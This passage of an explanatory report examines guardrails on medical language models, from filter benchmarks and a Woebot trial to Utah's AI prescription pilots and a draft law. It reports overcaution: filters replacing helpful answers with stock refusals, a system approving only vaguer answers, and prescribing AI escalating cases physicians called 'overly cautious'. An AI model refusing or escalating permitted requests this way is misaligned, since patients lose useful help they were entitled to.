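The paper is inconsistent about some of these results. For example, an appendix gives ShieldGemma a false-alarm rate of 1.3% instead of 5.3%, so the ranking of the middle two is uncertain.

As with fixed rules, the filter's benefit depended on the model. Mistral 7B, a small model, gave unsafe responses to 38.9% of the high-risk queries on its own and to 0.1% with the Llama Guard filter. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses to only 1.6% without the filter, so there was little left to prevent. But the filter replaced that model's careful refusals, which often pointed people to safe help, with a standard refusal, and the average score for safe helpfulness fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. A better standard message would recover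 part of that loss.

OpenAI's tool did even less for Llama 3.1 8B. The tool blocked almost half of the high-risk queries, but the share of unsafe responses stayed at 1.6% because the model would have handled nearly all of the blocked queries safely anyway.

These filters wouldn't help the patient on warfarin, who asks an innocent question and gets a dangerous answer. The patient-specific prescriptions from Khosravi and colleagues are closer to this case. The table shows how three existing guardrails performed on those prescriptions before and after training. After training, the guardrails also wrote out a check of each risk before giving a verdict.

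| Guardrail | Unsafe prescriptions caught, before and after training | Safe prescriptions flagged, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (first version) | 0.3% → 95.8% | 0.0% → 14.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.4% → 95.8% | 80.3% → 8.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 93.4% → 96.0% | 60.9% → 12.9% |

Before training, one of the three learned guardrails missed nearly all the unsafe prescriptions, and the other two flagged most of the safe ones. A filter's ability to block questions about poisoning is weak evidence of how well it handles drug interactions. A learned guardrail needs suitable training examples, much as a rule base needs suitable rules.

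Newer medical guardrails are designed to cover more kinds of danger. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a learned guardrail that checks safety, legal compliance and ethics. It has a fail-closed policy, which classifies an answer as unsafe if missing information leaves a serious concern unresolved. The largest version's mean F1 score, which balances missed dangers against false flags, is 87.4%. The developers also built the test, so this figure too partly measures agreement with their own definitions.

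None of these studies tested Wu and colleagues' rules and a learned guardrail on the same answers. In the fairest comparison so far, by Lyu and colleagues, fixed rules raised more false crisis alarms than the language-model judge.

### What CareGuardAI's parts contribute

*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines learned judgments with fixed limits to answer patients' questions. A small model classifies the question and looks for facts such as pregnancy. Fixed rules turn the result into instructions, such as "do not prescribe", for the model that writes the answer. Two more language-model checks then score the answer from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and one for invented or illogical claims. The software releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise it requests up to three revisions and blocks the answer if it still fails. A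 reply takes about 14 seconds on average.

The researchers removed one part at a time and ran each version on 200 questions from a test of invented medical claims.

| Version | Answers with both scores at 2 or below |
|---|---|
| Full system | 99.5% |
| Without the clinical-risk check | 98.0% |
| Without the invented-claims check | 58.0% |
| Without the controller | 39.0% |
| Writing model alone | 60% |

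The controller appears to matter most and the clinical-risk check hardly at all, but the version without the controller also made no revisions, so the test doesn't isolate the controller's effect. That version also did worse than the writing model alone, although both use the same model without the controller's instructions.

The other results are hard to reconcile too. Without the invented-claims check, 42% of answers scored 3 or higher for invented claims. The full system should therefore have revised about that many, but it reportedly revised 0.5%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the table can't show how much each part of the system contributes.

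A deeper problem is that the answers are graded by the same kind of check that the system uses to revise them. Since the system revises each answer until it passes, high scores are to be expected. No clinicians reviewed the answers, and the paper's opening example suggests that they might have disagreed with the scores. A woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. The unguarded model's answer refers her to her healthcare provider, explains that doctors sometimes recommend low doses to women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, and warns against regular or high doses. The paper classes this as a high-risk answer that prescribes medication. The approved answer says only that aspirin is sometimes used and carries risks, and refers her to her doctor. The unguarded answer is more informative and appears accurate.

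Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that the system may send people with minor problems to a doctor unnecessarily. A test that counts every referral as a safe answer can't detect these unnecessary referrals.

### A trial of a guarded mental-health program

At least one randomised trial has given real users a generative health chatbot with guardrails. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience*, compared two versions of Woebot, a program that guides people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. All the researchers worked for Woebot Health, the company that made it. In October 2023, they randomly assigned 160 American adults to use either a version with a language model (81 people) or a scripted version (79 people) for two weeks.

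The generative version had both learned and fixed guardrails. One classifier flagged messages with signs that users might harm themselves or others, and the software never sent flagged messages to the language model. Another classifier caught off-topic messages. The model had instructions not to diagnose or give medical advice. The cloud provider's content filter screened prompts and replies, and fixed checks then tested each reply's format and searched it for banned words.

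Afterwards, two team members read each of the 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question, so the true failure rate was probably below about 1 in 700. Neither group had any serious adverse events.

This is encouraging, but a reply could pass the review and still be poor. When a user wrote only that they were feeling hungover, the program answered that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories". The reviewers noted the reply as undesirable, but it passed because it broke none of the listed rules.

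The trial can't isolate the effect of the guardrails because no group used the language model without them. The scripted version generated no replies for the output checks to screen, so a difference between the groups would have reflected the language model and its guardrails together. The absence of serious harm in both groups could mean that the guardrails worked or that the model wouldn't have caused any in two weeks. The paper also doesn't report how often the output checks stopped a reply. If they never did, all 2,207 replies would have been the same without them.

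The participants were also at fairly low risk. The trial excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent. Campellone and colleagues suggest a "dismantling study", which would measure the effect of each layer separately.

The strictest possible fixed rule is to have people write every reply in advance. The program then can't invent anything, but it also can't adapt. Users said the scripted version understood their problem correctly in 69% of cases, compared with 98% for the generative version.

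### The missing evidence on patients

No published trial appears to have compared patients' health with and without fixed rules around a language model. The nearest is the Kenyan trial of AI Consult by Agweyu and colleagues, which tested a model that advises clinicians rather than rules that check a model.

Studies that do use fixed rules have not tested them on patients. *A deterministic large language model (LLM) framework* (Arriola-Montenegro, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a Mayo Clinic system for treating anaemia in people on dialysis. The system requires six fixed measurements, including haemoglobin level, and follows a hospital protocol for dosing. The researchers tested it on 600 simulated cases. In mental health, rules are rarely the main safeguard. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026), a review of published studies,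 found that the most common technical measures were extra training on selected data and carefully written instructions to the model.

### A trial that could settle the question

A good test would save the model's first answer to each question before any rule runs, then compare it with what the patient would have seen after the guardrail allowed, repaired or withheld it. Because both versions start from the same text, any difference comes from the guardrail. This would avoid the unexplained drop in violations in the Duke study, and raters would see the answers that the fixed messages replaced.

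Clinicians who don't know the rules would then rate how much harm each version could do if the patient relied on it, including harm from getting no answer. The guardrail would leave most answers unchanged, so raters could concentrate on the pairs that differ, but they should also rate a random sample of the identical pairs to find dangers the rules missed.

Keeping the raters blind would be difficult. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, experts could tell which answers came from a system that looked up clinical guidelines, so the researchers based their conclusions on measures that didn't depend on the raters. A standard message would be even easier to recognise. Showing each rater only one version of a case and varying the wording of the messages would help. Asking raters to guess which version they had seen would let readers judge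 how well the blinding worked.

The test should include a third version that withholds the same number of answers at random. Withholding 48.5% of Qwen's answers at random would have cut its violation rate from 65% to about 33%. A guardrail is useful only if it picks out dangerous answers better than chance, and a comparison with the unguarded model alone can't show that.

The number of questions a test needs depends on how often the model gives dangerous answers. *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions* compared two chatbots on 45 questions about a viral infection. Raters judged 3 of one chatbot's answers and 7 of the other's potentially harmful, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A study would need about 220 questions to detect a difference of that size reliably.

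The earlier review of AI Consult by Agweyu and colleagues, in which physicians found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of visits, is a reasonable starting point for estimating how many questions a guardrail study needs. If the rules prevented a third of that harm but created new harm in 0.5% of cases by withholding or spoiling good answers, about 550 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the net benefit. If a stronger model gave harmful answers only 0.5% of the time, and the rules prevented a third of that harm without creating any, the study would need about 4,700 questions.

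For each rule, the researchers should publish how often it fired, how many of the flagged answers the raters considered dangerous, and how many repairs fixed an answer and how many made one worse. They should also report how much staff time the flags took and how long patients waited for a person. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports simple counts of this kind. About 8% of participants in a small pilot triggered at least one safety alert, a clinician reviewed every alert, and none met the threshold for a phone call. A service can begin to plan its staffing from those counts, though the pilot excluded the people most likely to need a call.

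Ratings don't measure what patients would do with the answers, so the next step would be to randomly assign patients to the same model with or without the rules. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out that such trials have to balance the outcomes that matter most, such as deaths, against ones that are easier to attribute to the model. If 2% of patients had a bad outcome, as in the Kenyan trial, and the rules prevented a tenth of those outcomes, the trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group. A more practical outcome is whether patients acted on dangerous advice. For example, researchers could phone people who take warfarin a few days after they asked the model about pain to find out which painkiller they took.

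Sending some patients unchecked answers may be unethical, especially when the danger is as well known as taking warfarin with ibuprofen. If so, a pharmacist could review every answer in both groups before it is sent, but see the guardrail's flags in only one group. That trial would measure whether the flags help the pharmacist catch more dangerous answers. It wouldn't directly show how well the rules protect patients without a pharmacist's review, but the researchers could estimate this from the pharmacist's corrections and a log of flags that were recorded but not shown.

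## Fixed limits and human review in Utah's AI prescribing pilots

A chatbot that answers open questions can give almost any reply, so the people who write its rules have to anticipate the dangerous ones. For a service that does only one job, designers can instead list every action the software may take and have it refuse all others. This is the simplest deterministic guardrail because it only has to look up the requested action in the list.

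A list of permitted actions fails more safely than a list of forbidden ones. If a dangerous pair of drugs is missing from an interaction table, the software allows it, whereas a patient whose harmless drug is missing from a permitted list has to ask a doctor for it. New drugs stay off the permitted list until someone adds them, but someone still has to remove a drug when new dangers are discovered.

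Utah has used such lists since January 2026 to limit AI systems that issue prescriptions. Each system runs under a regulatory mitigation agreement, which changes how existing rules apply to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can't grant an agreement without the agency that regulates the industry.

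### Doctronic's 192 drugs

The first pilot covers prescription renewals by Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs by generic name. Doctronic's AI may renew one of these for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The AI may not start a new drug or change the treatment.

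The agreement excludes controlled substances, and Doctronic also left out injectable drugs. TownLift's *Utah’s new health pilot puts AI in charge of some prescription refills* (2026) reports that the pilot also excludes pain-management drugs, but that can't mean all painkillers, because the pilot's drug list includes ibuprofen and eight similar anti-inflammatory drugs.

Warfarin isn't on the list, so the patient with the sore knee would need a doctor to renew it. But if the same patient had an ibuprofen prescription from before starting warfarin, the list would allow its renewal. The list also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, two newer blood thinners that are risky to combine with ibuprofen. Because the list applies to each drug separately, it can't rule out dangerous combinations. Doctronic's AI has to catch those later, when it reviews the patient's other medicines.

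The list also names drugs without giving their form or maximum duration. It includes ketorolac, a strong anti-inflammatory. The US labelling says patients should take ketorolac tablets for no more than five days, but the shortest renewal is 30 days. Ketorolac also comes as eye drops, but the list puts it under pain and inflammation, not with the eye medicines. The agreement limits the number of renewals for each drug "based on the accepted standard of care", so another check may stop a 30-day renewal of the tablets. A list that gave each drug's form and maximum duration would stop it without relying on the AI's judgment.

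### What sends a renewal to a physician

The patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose from the photo, then looks up the patient's prescriptions in Surescripts, a national database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. A fixed rule can make this comparison because both prescriptions are on record.

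The AI then asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests the patient should have had. It escalates the case if the answers conflict or suggest a complication, or if the case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", which the agreement doesn't specify. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to Doctronic's physicians.

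A reporter who tried the service for Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) asked for a normally eligible drug. The software rejected the request and offered a video call with a doctor. The reporter had refilled the prescription recently, which may have been the reason.

A second pilot, run by Legion Health, renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists five triggers that require immediate referral to a clinician: suicidality, severe adverse effects, signs of mania, pregnancy, and a request for human review. These triggers are fixed, but the AI must detect most of them in what the patient writes, and it can miss a crisis at that step, as Lyu and colleagues' extractor did.

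### New prescriptions for acne

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adults in Utah fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles with a phone. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Anything else goes to Nolla's clinicians, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

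The short list matters more here than in the renewal pilots, because no doctor has examined the patient and chosen a drug beforehand. If the AI mistakes another skin condition for acne, the list limits the harm the wrong cream can do, but the cream won't help and the correct diagnosis may come late.

All three companies loosen physician review in stages. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes Nolla's plan. The plans compare as follows:

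| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients (two physicians each) |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Physician reviews a sample | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95% |

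Nolla's first stage lasts at least four weeks and its second at least eight. To advance, the company also needs written approval from the state and must have had no serious adverse events. In the third stage, a physician reviews the monthly sample and every case with a side effect or an escalation.

The safety target is easy to meet because serious harm from acne creams is so rare that even a poor system would probably cause none in 500 patients. The agreement target is more demanding. If physicians would agree with 90% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI would still have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement in its first 100 cases.

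Sampling works well for estimating an overall error rate but poorly for catching individual errors. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 of them are wrong. A 10% sample would include none of them about a third of the time. When it did include one, the patient might already have been using the cream for weeks.

### Doctronic's first five months

Doctronic has published results from the first five months of its pilot, when physicians reviewed every request. Its own physicians collected the data, though the state has since begun an independent review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the main figures:

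- The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases.
- The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time. In the other cases, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the request.
- At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.
- When the AI escalated a case for clinical reasons, physicians agreed 69% of the time and called the other 31% "overly cautious".

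The 97% figure is generous because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If every renewal had needed both physicians' approval, as Nolla's first stage requires, the rate could not have been above 91%. Neither rate would pass Legion's threshold, but 97% would pass Nolla's and 91% would not, so the choice of measure could decide whether a pilot advances.

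For every 100 requests, the first physician questioned about 6 or 7 of the AI's renewals, about 2 of which neither physician approved. Physicians also considered up to about 9 of the AI's escalations unnecessary. Its escalations were still far more accurate overall than typical medication alerts, of which only 20–40% point to a real problem. But the sample was small, and the physicians judged each renewal using the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new medicine, the reviewer might not have known that anything was missing.

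Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Tuning could reduce needless escalations, but it could also lead the system to approve requests that should have been escalated. After such a change, the published figures would describe an older version of the system. The agreement doesn't require the count of reviewed patients to restart after an update.

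The amount of review in the planned second phase is also unclear. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the state may have agreed to a change.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. An outside team that tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and noted hard stops against dispensing controlled substances. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. A clinician had to authorise every request,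 so the lack of incidents can't show how safe the AI would be alone.

### The physicians' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on April 20 calling for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. State officials had signed the pilot agreement the previous October, but the board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of it from news reports in January. The AP story, published by ABC News as *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), also reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor.

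The medical objection is that a renewal is a clinical decision, even if it usually looks like paperwork. The American College of Physicians points out that a doctor may need to consider new symptoms, laboratory results and other illnesses, and that a refill request can reveal that a patient is getting worse. It opposes letting an AI approve renewals unless a physician reviews each one at the time. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, makes a similar argument. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the example that Doctronic's AI can't measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but a pharmacist can.

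The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It declined to end the pilot, as KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports, and stressed that a physician was still reviewing every decision. The AI office has since set up a working group with the board. The office's director, Zach Boyd, says board members helped develop the Nolla pilot.

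Doctronic argues that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and that renewal delays lead people to stop taking medicines they need. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle says the system checks for drug interactions at every renewal. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the company tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before launch. He also says automating simple acne cases would free dermatologists to treat melanoma.

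Doctronic is right that its AI should be compared with ordinary renewals rather than an ideal appointment, but the pilot has no control group, so its data can't show whether patients do better or worse. The company's proposal cites a study in which its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 cases. Doctronic's founders were among the researchers, and the cases came from urgent care, which involves different decisions from renewing a long-term medicine.

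The objection about missing information is the hardest to answer with a list of drugs. Spironolactone, for example, is on the list and can raise potassium to dangerous levels. A fixed rule could block renewal without a recent potassium test, but the software would need the result, and patients may not remember it. Utah considered requiring access to patients' health records for the pilot, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), and weighed the advantages against the fact that clinicians often renew prescriptions with little information.

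State and federal law normally reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah waived its requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In October, Utah approved three more health pilots, including Nolla's. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that outside evaluators are taking part, which could reduce reliance on companies' own data.

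### What the draft law counts as review

On November 24, 2026, the AI office and a state representative, Dave Shallenberger, published a draft law on AI in medicine for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes its three classes of system:

- An assistive system drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides to.
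- A directive system can act on a patient's care first and have a provider look at the decision later, but it has to follow a written protocol with prior approval.
- An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses or decides on treatment, including prescriptions, with no meaningful review.

Review is meaningful only if a licensed provider judges "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it, and has the power to change or reject it. Five arrangements don't count: checking only a sample, checking outputs that patients already have, checking only that the software worked or that someone filled in a form, releasing outputs unless the provider intervenes, and giving the provider too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge each one.

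By this definition, most of the staged review in the pilots isn't meaningful:

| Stage of Nolla's pilot | Meaningful review under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Two physicians approve each prescription | Yes, if they have enough time and information |
| A physician reviews every case afterwards | No, because the patient already has the prescription |
| A physician reviews a monthly sample | No, because most cases get no review and the rest get it too late |

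The draft would still allow the later stages, since directive and autonomous systems could operate under a regulatory mitigation agreement, as Doctronic's pilot does now. A system like Nolla's would need such an agreement after the first stage, though it's hard to tell which of the two classes it would fall into, because it would prescribe before any review but also follow an approved plan. After-the-fact review and sampling would still help measure how well the system works, but a company couldn't present them as a physician's supervision of each prescription.

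The definition could also cover a chatbot service in which a pharmacist sees only the replies that fixed rules flag, because no clinician evaluates the rest. If recommending a painkiller counts as treatment, such a service would be autonomous no matter how good its rules were.

The condition about workload may be the hardest to enforce. A physician who has approved hundreds of sound renewals in a row may stop reading them closely, much as alert fatigue makes clinicians less responsive to warnings. The state could detect this by adding renewals with known errors to the queue and counting how many the physician catches.

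The draft would also require hospitals to record, for each AI tool, which version is running, who must review its output and who is told when it fails. A named contact might have helped with the broken alerts in Boston, which went unnoticed for years. On December 1, the draft still had no bill number, and the office was asking for comments on the text, which it called "not set in stone".

### Who answers for an ignored flag

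Suppose an AI writes a reply recommending ibuprofen to the patient on warfarin. A fixed rule flags the reply, but a busy clinician dismisses the flag and sends it, and the patient bleeds. The draft law would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong AI output had met the standard of care, provided the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. Here the flag could have revealed it, so the clinician would probably lose that protection. Without a flag, the patient could still win by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error.

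The presumption covers clinicians who follow wrong advice, but it doesn't seem to help a doctor who ignores a correct warning about their own order. Under the draft, neither using AI nor choosing not to use it is in itself a breach, so a jury would have to decide whether a reasonable doctor would have heeded the warning.

These rules could encourage developers to add flags, because each flag makes it harder for a clinician to claim that the error was hidden. However, the presumption doesn't protect developers or hospitals, who could be liable for how they select, configure or monitor a system. A hospital that left a useless rule running for years might therefore share the blame when a doctor dismissed a correct flag among thousands of false ones. For systems that act before any review, the draft would treat whoever controls them as a health care provider. A patient could sue any one controller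 for the full amount, and a mitigation agreement couldn't waive malpractice liability.

A study from Brown University suggests how jurors might judge an ignored flag. Its 652 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed in a patient's brain. Nonalgorithmic reports how many sided with the patient suing the radiologist:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% |
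| An AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| An AI had flagged the bleed, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

Ignoring a flag made the radiologist look more careless, but not when participants learned how often the flags were false. The last figure is lower than the first, but with this many participants the difference could easily be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't show that an unreliable AI protects a doctor better than no AI.

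Medication alerts are often wrong more than half the time, so a doctor who overrode one might benefit from telling the jury its false-alarm rate, if someone has measured it. From December 28, 2026, a federal rule will no longer require certified record systems to disclose how a predictive tool performs, but Utah's draft would make hospitals obtain that information before using such a tool. Real jurors would also hear lawyers on both sides and deliberate, and they might be less forgiving if the doctor could have checked the alert in ten seconds.

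In a second study, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Pharmacists who form their own view before seeing a chatbot's reply might therefore be less likely to be found liable, and less prone to automation bias.
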